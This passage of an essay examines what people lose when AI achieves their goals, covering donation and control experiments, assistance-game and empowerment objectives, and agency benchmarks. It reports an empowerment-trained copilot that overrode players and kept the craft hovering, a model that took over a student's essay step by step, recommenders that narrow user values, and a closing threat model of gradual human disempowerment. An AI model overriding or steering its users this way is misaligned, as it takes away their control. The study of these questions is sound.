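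The losses may also fall unevenly. In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Brett Karlan asks whether superhuman AI undermines the value of human achievements. According to Scripter, he worries most about people who are already disadvantaged. A technician whose one skilled task has been automated may not be able to find another project or direct the machines, as an eminent scientist often can. Nyholm has since described a wider "meaning gap". As Big Think summarizes it, people hand over activities they used to find meaningful, and nothing equivalent replaces them.

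Vacek (2026), in *AI and the gaps on the bright side of responsibility*, agrees that the gaps are real but argues that we can fill them by stretching concepts such as collective or proxy responsibility, so that people deserve praise for the good things AI systems do. We might praise the system's developers for the cure, or the scientific community whose knowledge they used. Somebody would then get the credit, but Helen still wouldn't have the ten years of work, and on Bradford's theory most of the value was in the work. *Artificial achievements* instead fills the gap by counting the achievement as the machine's own, which doesn't give it to any person.

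### Whether games could replace what people lose

People could also look for achievement elsewhere. Scripter describes Danaher's earlier argument that AI may cut people off from discovering truths and doing good, which would leave them with art and games. Danaher speculated that people might live meaningful lives in a society built around playing games in virtual worlds.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts rules against the easiest way of getting it there because those rules make the game possible. In Suits's utopia, machines supply everything people need, and games are all that remains worth doing. Someone who still enjoys carpentry can build a house, but he is playing a game, since he could have had the house by asking.

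A challenge can be worthwhile even if an AI system could remove it at any moment. Golfers could always have carried the ball to the hole, and this doesn't spoil the game, because a golfer's goal is participatory. Computers have been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, and people still play. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) uses chess to reject two extreme views: that human thought has some ineffable special status, and that asking about its value becomes pointless once AI surpasses it. The Go player Lee Sedol did lose the chance to be the best player, human or machine, but very few people ever had that chance.

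Games can therefore supply the difficulty that Bradford's theory requires, but they are less able to satisfy theories that also require the result to be worth having. Suppose Helen decides to find the cure again without looking at the machine's answer, and succeeds after ten years. Her work was as difficult as it would have been before, but it saves nobody. Hurka would rank it below the original discovery. Danaher and Nyholm say that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, and avoiding a published answer looks arbitrary unless Helen treats the search as a game. Portmore lists climbing Everest and learning Latin as achievements that needn't leave any mark on the world. But if Helen wanted to leave a mark, a life full of such achievements wouldn't make up for what she lost.

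Helen would also find it hard to keep going. A marathon runner who quits doesn't finish, but Helen could look up the answer on any bad afternoon and have the whole cure. Similarly, a programming student who gives in and uses AI still gets a program that works. Since Bradford values the exercise of the will, resisting this temptation might make the achievement greater. But that doesn't help people who give in, like the student who felt too dependent on AI to work alone. Chess tournaments deal with this by banning phones, and people who want to keep other challenges may need similar rules.

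Suits himself doubted that games would be enough. At the end of his book, he imagines that many people in utopia decide their lives are hardly worth living if they are only playing. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those made by computers, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Eventually they outlaw the use of the computers. They miss being needed, and no game can provide that if everyone knows the obstacles are unnecessary.

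Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world where technology has solved every practical problem and human effort is no longer useful for anything. He suggests that people could take on artificial purposes, as players take on the aims of a game. He also looks for purposes in people's ties to one another, where a person's own effort may still be necessary. For example, if a girl wants her father to teach her to swim, an AI instructor wouldn't give her what she wants, even if it taught her in half the time.

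## Experiments on how much people value their own part

On several theories, what Helen loses when an AI system finds the cure she was looking for depends on how much she wanted to find it herself. People's accounts of such wishes are hard to trust, since someone who wanted the glory of a cure may not like to admit it. Economists have instead given people real money and measured how much they will give up to play a part in a result.

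### What donors do when somebody else gives

Suppose a donor plans to buy a child $26 worth of books. The government then taxes her $6 and spends it on books for the same child. If she gives only so that the child has books, she will cut her gift by $6, which leaves the child with as many books as before and her with as much to spend on herself. If she also enjoys giving, or would feel guilty about giving less, she will cut her gift by less than $6. Economists call the cut "crowding out".

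In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), the economist James Andreoni modeled donors who have such additional motives, which he called a desire for a "warm glow". In this model, a donor's utility *U*(*x*, *G*, *g*) depends on her own consumption *x*, the total that the charity receives *G*, and her own gift *g*. Her gift therefore counts twice, as part of the total and in its own right. An impure altruist cares about all three variables, while a pure altruist cares only about *x* and *G*, so the pure altruist's goal for the charity is outcome-only.

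A common version of the model is

*U* = (1 − α − β) ln *x* + α ln *G* + β ln *g*,

where α is the weight on the total and β is the weight on her own gift. The logarithms mean that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Let *w* be her income and *o* be what others give, so that *x* = *w* − *g* and *G* = *o* + *g*.

If β = 0, she wants the charity to get a share α of all the money available, her own (*w*) and other people's (*o*). She therefore gives α(*w* + *o*) − *o*. A tax that moves $6 from *w* to *o* leaves *w* + *o* unchanged, so her gift falls by the full $6.

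If α = 0, she gives β*w*, regardless of what others give. She still gives less after the tax, but only because she is poorer.

If she cares about both, she gives up to the point where another dollar is worth the same to her whether she keeps it or gives it away:

(1 − α − β)/*x* = α/*G* + β/*g*.

The table shows the calculated gifts of three imaginary donors. In each pair of cases, $6 moves from the donor to a foundation that also pays for the books. Crowding out is the reduction in the donor's gift divided by that $6.

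| Donor | Foundation $4, donor has $46 | Foundation $10, donor has $40 | Crowding out | Foundation $28, donor has $46 | Foundation $34, donor has $40 | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the total matters (α = 0.6, β = 0) | $26.00 | $20.00 | 100% | $16.40 | $10.40 | 100% |
| Both matter (α = 0.5, β = 0.1) | $26.30 | $20.91 | 90% | $20.03 | $15.68 | 73% |
| Only her own gift matters (α = 0, β = 0.6) | $27.60 | $24.00 | 60% | $27.60 | $24.00 | 60% |

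The donor who cares about both the result and her own gift behaves almost like a pure altruist while the foundation gives little. Once the child has plenty of books, another one does less good, so the wish to give makes up more of the donor's reason for giving. Her crowding out falls from 90 to 73 per cent, although her preferences haven't changed. The donor who cares only about her own gift still cuts it by 60 per cent of the tax. So we can't infer how much a person cares about the result from a single measurement of crowding out.

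### Books for children after a fire

The budgets in the table come from an experiment in *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017). It paired each of 85 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child, aged between one and twelve, whose home had suffered severe fire damage. The American Red Cross would give the child the books straight after the fire. Each student knew that only she and a research foundation could pay for the books, so she couldn't assume that another donor would make up the difference.

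Each student made six decisions, with the foundation giving between $4 and $34 and the student holding $40 or $46. The researchers drew one of the six at random and carried it out. They kept the choices anonymous, so students had little reason to give just to impress others. The design comes close to the substitution test, because a dollar from the foundation bought the child exactly what a dollar from the student would have.

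On average, students gave $20.82, about half of what they had. At the low level, $6 was moved from the student to the foundation, raising the foundation's contribution from $4 to $10. Students cut their gifts by 97 cents for each dollar moved, which is statistically indistinguishable from a full cut. At the high level, where the same shift raised the foundation's contribution from $28 to $34, they cut their gifts by 82 cents per dollar, and chance doesn't easily explain the 18-cent shortfall. If the researchers had tested only the low level, they would have concluded that the students cared only about the books. The evidence that crowding out was smaller at the high level than at the low level is weaker, since a difference this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time even if there were no real difference.

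When Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues fitted the model to the whole group, they got a weight of 0.594 on the total and 0.021 on the student's own gift, which is about 3 per cent of the two weights combined. Individual students differed a good deal. Of the 78 students for whom the researchers could estimate separate weights, 37 cared only about the total, 8 only about their own gift, and 33 about both. Only five of those 33 put more weight on their own gift than on the total.

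An AI system that helps a cause doesn't usually take money from the people who support it. A closer comparison is between decisions in which the foundation gave more while the student's own money stayed the same. For each extra dollar from the foundation, students cut their gifts by 64 cents at the low level and by 42 cents at the high level, so the child still ended up with more.

The estimated weights also imply that concern for the child stops giving a person any reason to donate once others have given enough. For someone with $40, that amount is about $62. Her first dollar would then be worth as much to her if she kept it (0.385/40) as if it went toward the child's books (0.594/62). By the same formula she would still give about $7, but only because of the warm glow. This is an extrapolation, since the foundation never gave more than $34. If the pattern holds for other causes, then as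 AI systems meet more of a need, the people who still help will increasingly do so for the sake of having helped.

Warm glow isn't quite the same as wanting a part in the result. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues mention a donor who feels guilty unless she gives away a certain percentage of her income. She could relieve her guilt just as well by giving to a hospital, so she doesn't especially want a part in getting this child books. Because of donors like her, the weight people put on their own gift overstates their participatory goals. It may also understate them, because paying involves little participation. A student might not mind whose money bought the books but still care a great deal about who reads them to the child.

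Other experiments have found a larger role for warm glow. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues list crowding out of 71.5 per cent in an earlier study by Andreoni and 73.7 per cent in one by Bolton and Katok. Eckel, Grossman and Johnston found either no crowding out or complete crowding out, depending on how they framed the tax. People's attachment to their own gift may therefore depend on whether they think the taxed money was theirs. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues expect their own figures to fit other humanitarian charities better than, for example, gifts to a donor's old university.

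### Paying to keep a decision

Some people also want to be the one who decides. This is hard to measure, because a person who keeps a decision may expect to make it better than anyone else would. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the two motives. A participant could either choose a project and how much to spend on making it succeed, or leave both choices to another participant. The researchers found the point at which she valued keeping the decision and handing it over equally. Each option amounted to a lottery with known odds and prizes, and she later put a cash value on each lottery when she had nothing to decide.

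Suppose the lottery from keeping the decision is worth $20 to a participant, and the lottery from handing it over is worth $23. She had treated the two as equally good when the first came with the right to decide, so that right must have been worth $3 to her. The large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose whether to win money if they answered a quiz question correctly or if a partner answered a different question correctly. Based on their own estimates of the chances, participants who wanted only the money would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time. They bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time, and on average were willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings from these bets to do so.

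Owens and colleagues' 2012 working paper gives more detail, with some different figures. The 108 participants were mostly students at the University of Delaware. In the main versions of the experiment, each participant looked at 20 logic questions for 15 seconds apiece, ten from her own quiz and ten from her partner's. She estimated the chance that the person assigned each question would answer it correctly. She learned only afterwards that she would make ten bets, each worth $20. If she gave herself a 50 per cent chance on one question and her partner 56 per cent on another, betting on herself lowered her expected winnings by 6 per cent of $20, or $1.20.

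Asking for the estimates first matters because people tend to be overconfident, and someone who bets on herself because she wrongly thinks she is better at logic puzzles is only trying to win. In the versions that asked for estimates first, participants bet on themselves 59.9 per cent of the time. They would have done so 50 per cent of the time if their beliefs had been accurate and they had cared only about money. Overconfidence explains about two thirds of the gap, and the wish for control explains the rest. Another 22 participants chose without giving any estimates, and bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time. Perhaps those who gave estimates felt silly choosing an option they had just rated as worse.

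The average does not show that many participants would pay nothing for control. On a cautious reading, 45 of the 69 participants who made consistent trade-offs between money and control would pay neither to keep control nor to avoid it, while 18 paid to keep it and 6 paid to avoid it. But many of the 45 still preferred to bet on themselves when it was free. Of the 26 in this group who faced at least one tie, where both bets seemed equally likely to win, 19 chose themselves every time.

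Participants favoured themselves mainly when doing so cost them little money. When their own chance of answering correctly was within 10 percentage points of their partner's, they bet on themselves in 65.8 per cent of cases, compared with the 53.8 per cent expected if they cared only about money. When the gap was more than 20 points, they almost always bet on whoever was more likely to be right. If people treat AI systems as they treated these partners, they will keep a task when the system is slightly better at it and hand it over when the system is far better.

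One version of the experiment gave participants much more information about their partners, including a score on an earlier quiz. In that version, the overall preference for betting on oneself shrank to just 0.4 percentage points. Much of this drop came from a few participants who repeatedly bet on their partners at a cost, and the average premium per person did not fall. Only 26 people took part in that version, so it is hard to know how much of the preference remains when people know exactly whom they would be relying on.

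### Why deciding is different from doing

Neither experiment let people choose whether to do any work. In the one by Bartling and colleagues, the "effort" was a sum of money that bought a better chance of success. In the quiz, participants had to answer all their own questions however they bet, so someone who bet on her partner did just as much thinking, but her winnings didn't depend on it.

People can value directing work without valuing the skill and effort of doing it, or the reverse. A diner who insists on choosing her own dish usually doesn't want to cook it. A choir singer may love to sing and be happy to let the conductor pick the music. If Ruth would pay to decide which grant her library applies for, she wouldn't necessarily pay to write the application. An AI system that left every decision to her could still take away something she enjoys, such as the writing.

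Even the wish to decide may be easy to satisfy. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a 2016 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly adjust the result. If a small adjustment is enough, an algorithm can do nearly all the work and still leave a person some say in the result.

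The same paper cites Neri and Rommeswinkel, who found that people prefer others not to affect their payoffs. This dislike of interference may account for part of what looks like a wish for control. Someone who minds only that another person is in charge doesn't care about her own part, and might be just as content with a coin toss. Whether she would mind an AI system being in charge probably depends on whether she sees it as more like another person or more like a coin toss.

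### When an AI system does part of the work

In 2025 Wu and colleagues reported four online experiments in *Scientific Reports*, with a total of more than 3,500 participants. Some participants did a task, such as drafting an email, with generative AI, while others did it alone. Everyone then did a different task without AI. The AI improved people's work on the first task, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. People who had used AI on the first task felt more in control on the second, but also less motivated and more bored.

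People's motivation fell on the task they did alone, where they had the whole job to themselves again, so the drop doesn't show that the AI system had taken away a part of the work they valued. They may have found writing unaided tedious after seeing how quickly a machine could do it. The rise in their sense of control is better evidence that they had lost something by working with the system. But the experiments measured how people felt, not what they would have given up to feel otherwise, so they can't put a value on the loss as the quiz experiment did.

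How people use an AI system seems to matter more than whether they use it. A study of about 270 professionals, reported by Penn State, found that passive use, such as copying and pasting the system's responses, can make people doubt their skills and find their work meaningless. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* similarly concludes that when people play a passive role in the early stages of creative work, they may be less satisfied and the work may be worse. The best writers may suffer most from being left out, perhaps because they have the most to contribute.

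Other researchers ask whether people feel that the finished work is theirs. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) defines psychological ownership as the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of legal ownership. Studies summarized in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) suggest that this feeling roughly increases with how much a person contributed. Writers felt less ownership when they edited an AI system's text than when the system edited theirs. They felt more when they worked its suggestions into the text by hand than when the program inserted them automatically. They also felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they had written longer prompts.

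The feeling of ownership has little to do with who gets the credit. In one of these studies, participants felt little ownership of a message written entirely by the AI system, but didn't name the system as its author either. A lack of ownership also doesn't have to be a loss, since a person can feel that an email isn't really hers and be delighted not to have written it.

### Tasks people are glad to hand over

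Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe two things they had recently done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that didn't. The tasks that didn't feel like their own were often routine emails, lookups and formatting, which people could have done themselves but preferred to delegate. One participant would have preferred not to have had the task at all. For tasks like these, people seem to have had outcome-only goals all along.

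Sixty-three per cent of participants said that, without AI, they could definitely have done the task they didn't own, but only 42 per cent said this of the task they did own. Two participants had long wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but couldn't draw. They provided the stories and the vision, an AI system provided the pictures, and one felt that this was "truly honoring my younger self". Both participants had realized and instrumental success in that goal, and would have had neither kind of success without AI, although most people would say that the system did the illustrating.

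Being present without being in charge bothered participants. "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one said. They also disowned work they couldn't understand, such as a program whose code they couldn't follow. But some felt that a bad draft had helped make the final version theirs, because rejecting it had taught them what they wanted.

Only 52 people completed this survey, and they were not a representative sample. Wei and colleagues recruited them mainly through their own networks, mailing lists and social media. Most were highly educated, heavy users of AI, who have presumably found ways of using it that they like. Participants also picked the tasks themselves and explained their feelings afterwards. Someone who is proud of a book may conclude that she led the work on it, so the survey can't show that leading the work causes the pride.

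Some studies find that AI makes people more motivated. The review section of *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* describes two such studies. In one, Iranian students of English who had help from ChatGPT wrote more accurately and were more motivated than a comparison group. In the other, Duolingo and related AI tools increased the motivation of language learners in China during an eight-week course by making them feel more in control and less anxious. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links employees' collaboration with AI to more meaningful work, greater confidence in their own creativity and greater engagement.

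These results may be consistent with the others, because the two kinds of AI use leave people different amounts to do. A student who wants to speak English has a participatory goal, since nobody can learn it for her. A program that corrects her sentences leaves the learning to her and makes her more likely to succeed. An employee who copies an AI system's report into an email has hardly anything to do. None of these studies directly compares the two kinds of use for the same people and the same goal, so this explanation is still a guess.

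### From a $20 bet to a life's goal

The donation experiment is good evidence that some people have outcome-only goals. Nearly half of the students whose preferences the researchers could estimate gave as if it made no difference who paid for the books. Most of the others put more weight on the books than on their own gift. An advocate of AI who says that people mainly want problems solved can fairly cite these results.

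But the crowding-out test only works for goals that somebody else can meet. A foundation can buy a child books, but it can't run a marathon for a student or be her friend. The test leaves out goals like the last two, so its results don't show what share of people's goals they make up. Helping a family whose home has burned down is also urgent, and most people would think it wrong to dwell on their own part in it. The students might have behaved differently if the money had gone towards painting a mural in their own hall of residence.

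Small stakes could make people's own part look either more or less important than it is. Betting on oneself in the quiz cost the average participant about a dollar, a small price for feeling independent. It would be rash to scale this up and predict that a patient would accept a 10 per cent lower chance of recovery to choose her own treatment, since participants stopped paying once the price rose far enough.

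The experiments may also understate how much people value their own part. The students had only just heard about the child, and the quiz participants had no long-standing commitment to the questions. Helen had spent fifteen years searching for a cure. If Portmore is right that success matters more to people who have sacrificed more for it, an hour-long experiment will not capture most of what she stands to lose. Students who let the foundation provide the books could also still give to another cause. None of the participants had to consider what it would be like if something else always achieved their goals before they could.

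A better test would start with projects that people already have. Researchers could find amateurs who have spent years on a family history or a symphony, offer each of them a free finished version, and see who takes it. They could then offer money to those who refuse, to measure how much they value their own part, and ask everyone again a year later. The mathematicians who woke up to proofs of their favourite conjectures had a similar experience, but nobody asked them beforehand whether they would accept the proofs.

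## What AI assistants are designed and tested to give people

Designers of AI assistants have to decide what an assistant should do when users don't say how much of the work they want to do themselves. Suppose Maya asks for help with a speech for her sister's wedding. The assistant can't tell from her request whether she only wants a good speech to read out or wants to have written it herself. Researchers have proposed several objectives for assistants, and these would lead to different speeches.

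### Working out what she wants and maximizing it

In an assistance game, a person and an AI system share the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to a 2014 paper by Fern and colleagues and to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. The system starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have and updates these probabilities as it observes her actions. Because both benefit when it learns what she wants, she has a reason to teach it.

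Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps someone make office supplies. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. If she does the same with the robot, it might conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, it can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. Her own two items account for only 1 of that 51, so her choice matters mainly because of what the robot infers from it.

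The reward in this example depends on how many paperclips and staples are made, regardless of who makes them. The robot therefore pursues realized success, and once it knows what the person wants, it has no reason to leave her anything to do.

The general framework doesn't require this indifference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the person's own actions, so it can represent participatory goals, which involve the person's own part in achieving them. But the designer has to include such goals among those to which the system gives some probability. If the system gives zero probability to Maya wanting to write the speech herself, nothing she does will raise it.

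Suppose the designer has included this possibility. A speech written by the assistant would be worth 9 to Maya. One she wrote with its help would be worth 7, or 12 if she cares about having written it. If *p* is the probability that she cares, the expected value is 9 if the assistant writes the speech and 7 + 5*p* if it helps her write it, so helping is better only if *p* is above 0.4. At *p* = 0.3, an assistant that had to guess would write the speech. If it asks her first, the expected value rises to 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 9 = 9.9, so it should ask unless the time and annoyance to her would outweigh the gain of 0.9.

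Recent work keeps the same objective. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) compares the total reward the person and the assistant collect with a fixed fraction of what the best joint plan would have collected. Maya's own part in achieving her goal counts toward this measure only if her reward already includes it.

### Increasing her influence over what happens

Other researchers have tried to help people without working out their goals. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the other end, or it could move the objects so that she can walk. She reaches the other end either way, but she is the main actor only if she walks.

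Their method rewards the robot for increasing the person's empowerment, which measures how much her actions influence later events. Formally, her empowerment in a state *s* is the maximum mutual information between her actions *A* and the later state *S*′:

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*), where *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*) = *H*(*S*′ | *s*) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*, *s*).

*H* is uncertainty measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Mutual information is how much knowing what she did reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over all the ways she might assign probabilities to her actions.

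Suppose she can press one of two buttons, each of which opens a different door. If she is equally likely to press either, there is one bit of uncertainty about which door will open. Knowing which button she pressed removes all of it, so her empowerment is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If both buttons open the same door, there is no uncertainty to remove, and her empowerment is 0. If each button opens the wrong door one time in ten, knowing her choice still leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so her empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

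Du and colleagues compared the empowerment method with goal inference in a simulation where four blocks trapped a person and only the assistant could move them. When the assistant used goal inference and considered just two goals, one of them correct, the person always succeeded, taking 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal wasn't on the assistant's list, she succeeded only 55 per cent of the time, because the assistant sometimes put a block on the spot she was trying to reach. With the empowerment method, she always succeeded but took 4.8 steps.

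The researchers also had 20 people play a difficult spacecraft-landing video game with an AI copilot that could override their controls. The players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot's training had rewarded a rough substitute for empowerment, and 17 per cent when it hadn't. But if the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, because landing would have used up its options. An assistant that took the same approach to Maya's speech might keep every opening line available until Saturday and leave her with no speech.

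### Empowering users of language models

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming assistants. A programmer has little influence over the result when she types code that is easy to predict, so they trained the assistant to write only that code and stop where she has a real choice to make.

A language model estimates how likely each continuation is, and the assistant learns to add words only while the probability of the whole suggestion stays at or above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.4. The first three have a combined probability of 0.86, but adding the fourth would lower it to 0.34, so the assistant stops after three. In Maya's speech, it might complete "For those who don't know me, I'm the bride's" with "sister" and then leave her to choose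 a story.

In simulations where one language model played the programmer, this training nearly tripled the share of problems solved, on average, compared with a more standard form of training. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to try two assistants without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the empowering one more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, versus 333 from the other, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8 per cent of its suggestions and 6 per cent of the other's. The study used short programming puzzles and a small model that is now old, so it is weak evidence about larger projects.

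People sometimes want to do predictable work themselves. "I love you both" may be the most predictable line in Maya's speech and the one she would least like a program to write. Ellis and colleagues also suggest that agents could automatically take actions that a user would predictably have taken. That would put Maya on the lowest rung of the ladder of delegation, where an agent anticipates her wish and she does nothing.

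There is some reason to expect people with more influence to get more of what they want. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts a proof that, under certain assumptions, an agent's influence sets a minimum for how well it does on average across many possible goals. The paper is about AI agents' own influence, but similar reasoning applies to people, since someone who can reach many outcomes is more likely to be able to reach the one she wants.

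But influence is a form of freedom, close to what Sen calls agency freedom, and a person can have it without using it. Maya could have every tool she needs to write a speech and still let her brother write it. Her empowerment would be high because the formula measures what she could do, but she would have no instrumental success.

Ellis and colleagues use a variant called effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. This is closer to measuring participation, but it still doesn't measure whether the person achieves anything. For example, someone who hits letter keys at random can have up to log₂ 26 (about 4.7) bits of influence over a text with each keystroke.

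Increasing one person's influence can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can empower its user while leaving a bystander with no action that would change the result.

### What the tests measure

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how far AI assistants support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to willfully shape her future by acting. It covered six behaviours, with 500 test requests for each written by a language model. Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded each reply out of ten, deducting points for faults. In one test, a statistics student asks for guidance on a problem without a direct explanation. A reply loses seven points for giving the final answer and four for asking no guiding questions, with a minimum score of zero.

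The table gives the average score of 25 models released between February 2024 and August 2025. Sturgeon and colleagues did not sort the behaviours by the user's role, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average | The user's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage Learning | Guides her without giving the answer | 33.5% | She does some of the work. |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaves a major life decision to her | 39.2% | She makes the decision. |
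| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for essential information she left out | 24.2% | The assistant consults her. |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Respects her unusual values when advising her | 42.1% | Her values guide the advice. |
| Correct Misinformation | Points out a false claim in her message | 39.6% | She is better informed, whether or not she acts. |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declines to be, for example, her boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% | None in particular. |

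Only the first two behaviours in the table directly concern whether people take part in the work. An assistant could ask Maya good questions about her sister, earn full marks for clarifying her request, and then write every word of the speech. The questions would make her more likely to get a speech she likes, but her answers would be her only contribution to it.

Sturgeon and colleagues describe overall support as low to moderate. The models' average scores ranged from 18 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini to 55 per cent for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Meta's. On leaving important decisions to the user, developers' scores ranged from 18 per cent for xAI to 60 per cent for Anthropic.

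They later ran a smaller set of 600 tests on nine models from 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71, while the other seven scored between 31 per cent (GPT-5.4 mini) and 44 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The scores also depended on the instructions given before the conversation. Models left important decisions to users much more often when told to support the user's autonomy than when told to be direct, with an average difference of 30 points. A company that builds a product on one of these models can therefore considerably change how much the model leaves to users.

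These tests assess a single reply, but an assistant can take over a task gradually. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports how ten recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, behaved in 48,540 simulated conversations. In one, a model first asked a student for her own ideas, then supplied a thesis, an outline and a complete essay.

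Learning was the models' weakest area. They showed the desirable behaviours in 46 per cent of the relevant tests and avoided the undesirable ones in only 16 per cent. The simulated users were often trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often the models behave badly in ordinary use. MIT Media Lab also cautions that passing a test of agency support doesn't show that users become more autonomous.

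### How getting what one intends can leave fewer options

An assistant that always does what its user intends might seem safe for her agency. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that it isn't. Their argument has four steps:

1. People's intentions depend partly on their surroundings, which increasingly include AI systems.
2. A system that aims for a person's approval can find better solutions for her, or it can make her wishes simpler and easier to predict.
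3. Simplifying her wishes is often easier than solving her problems.
4. She may not notice, because people can feel in control when they aren't.

They illustrate this with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among four equally good options. The values she places on them drift at random, but over 10,000 choices she keeps choosing all four. The researchers then add a system that recommends whichever option it expects her to value most. Each recommendation raises that option's value to her by 1/200 of the size of the random changes. Eventually she chooses one option almost every time. She also collects more reward than she did without the system, so by her new values she has more realized success.

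The simulation shows that a small, steady influence can outweigh much larger random ones, which partly cancel each other out. But it assumes that recommendations make people value an option more. Real people also get bored, and some avoid whatever a machine keeps recommending.

The argument is more convincing for a long series of requests than for one. Suppose Maya uses the assistant for every toast, birthday card and letter of condolence. It learns that she accepts short, warm drafts with one joke, so it keeps offering them. In time she may forget that she ever liked anything else, and although she would still get what she intends each time, she would intend a narrower range of things.

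Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems should separately assess how each action affects the goals people will be able to pursue later, with a penalty for losing any of them. Drawing partly on Sen, they define agency as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being. As with empowerment, a person can keep agency in this sense while doing nothing. For example, an assistant could preserve Maya's ability to write speeches even if she never writes one.

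### The objection that this is paternalistic

Suppose Maya works two jobs and only wants a good speech to read out. If the assistant responds with writing exercises, it puts its own view of what is good for her ahead of hers. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) bases a formal account of assistance on the capability approach and lists unjustified paternalism among the ways attempts to help can go wrong. In their view, an assistive system must help people advance the plans and projects that matter to them. If writing the speech isn't one of Maya's projects, coaching her to write it doesn't assist her.

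Refusing to write the speech can even reduce her empowerment. If the assistant will either write it or coach her, as she chooses, she has one bit of influence over the kind of help she gets, and she loses that bit if the assistant will only coach her.

The two behaviours in HumanAgencyBench that concern taking part differ in whether the model is meant to do what users ask. In the learning tests, users ask for guidance without the answer, so a model that gives the answer goes against their wishes. In the tests on important decisions, users ask the model to decide for them, giving reasons such as stress, and the model scores well if it declines. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that people shouldn't rely on current models for such decisions in a brief exchange. This is a sensible precaution while the advice may be bad, but it isn't a reason to make people decide for themselves once the advice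 is good.

The objection applies more strongly to Mitelut and colleagues. They want AI systems, rather than people, to do more of the judging about what preserves agency. They even think it feasible that "truly safe AIs that self-select goals for humans" would do more for well-being than systems that pursue the goals people choose. When they consider whether people might reasonably give up agency for a safer life, they ask who would have the right to decide this for everyone, and whether handing over nearly all control could ever be safe. Those are good questions about a whole society losing influence, but they don't justify making Maya write her own speech.

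The objection is harder to apply when a person's wishes conflict. Suppose Maya tells the assistant on Monday to make her write the speech herself, whatever she says later, but on Friday night begs it for a finished one. If it refuses, it enforces her own rule, but she may have nothing to read at the wedding. It could remind her of what she said on Monday and offer to help her finish, then write the speech if she still wants it to.

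## Whether goals go on being met once people stop taking part

Maya needs a speech for one wedding, so it hardly matters to her whether the assistant will still serve her well in ten years. Other goals need continual work. Ruth's library needs a new grant every year, and an aid worker wants to prevent famine next year as well as this year. For such goals, taking part could matter even to someone who doesn't care about achievement, because the goals might stop being met once people stop taking part.

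### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to whole societies, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures have depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
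2. This dependence has kept institutions roughly in line with what people want. People can vote and choose what to buy, and an institution that treats them badly enough may lose the work it relies on.
3. AI systems will come to do more of this work better or more cheaply. Competition will push institutions to use them, and those that refuse will lose out to those that don't.
4. Institutions can then neglect people at little cost to themselves, so the pressure to serve people weakens.
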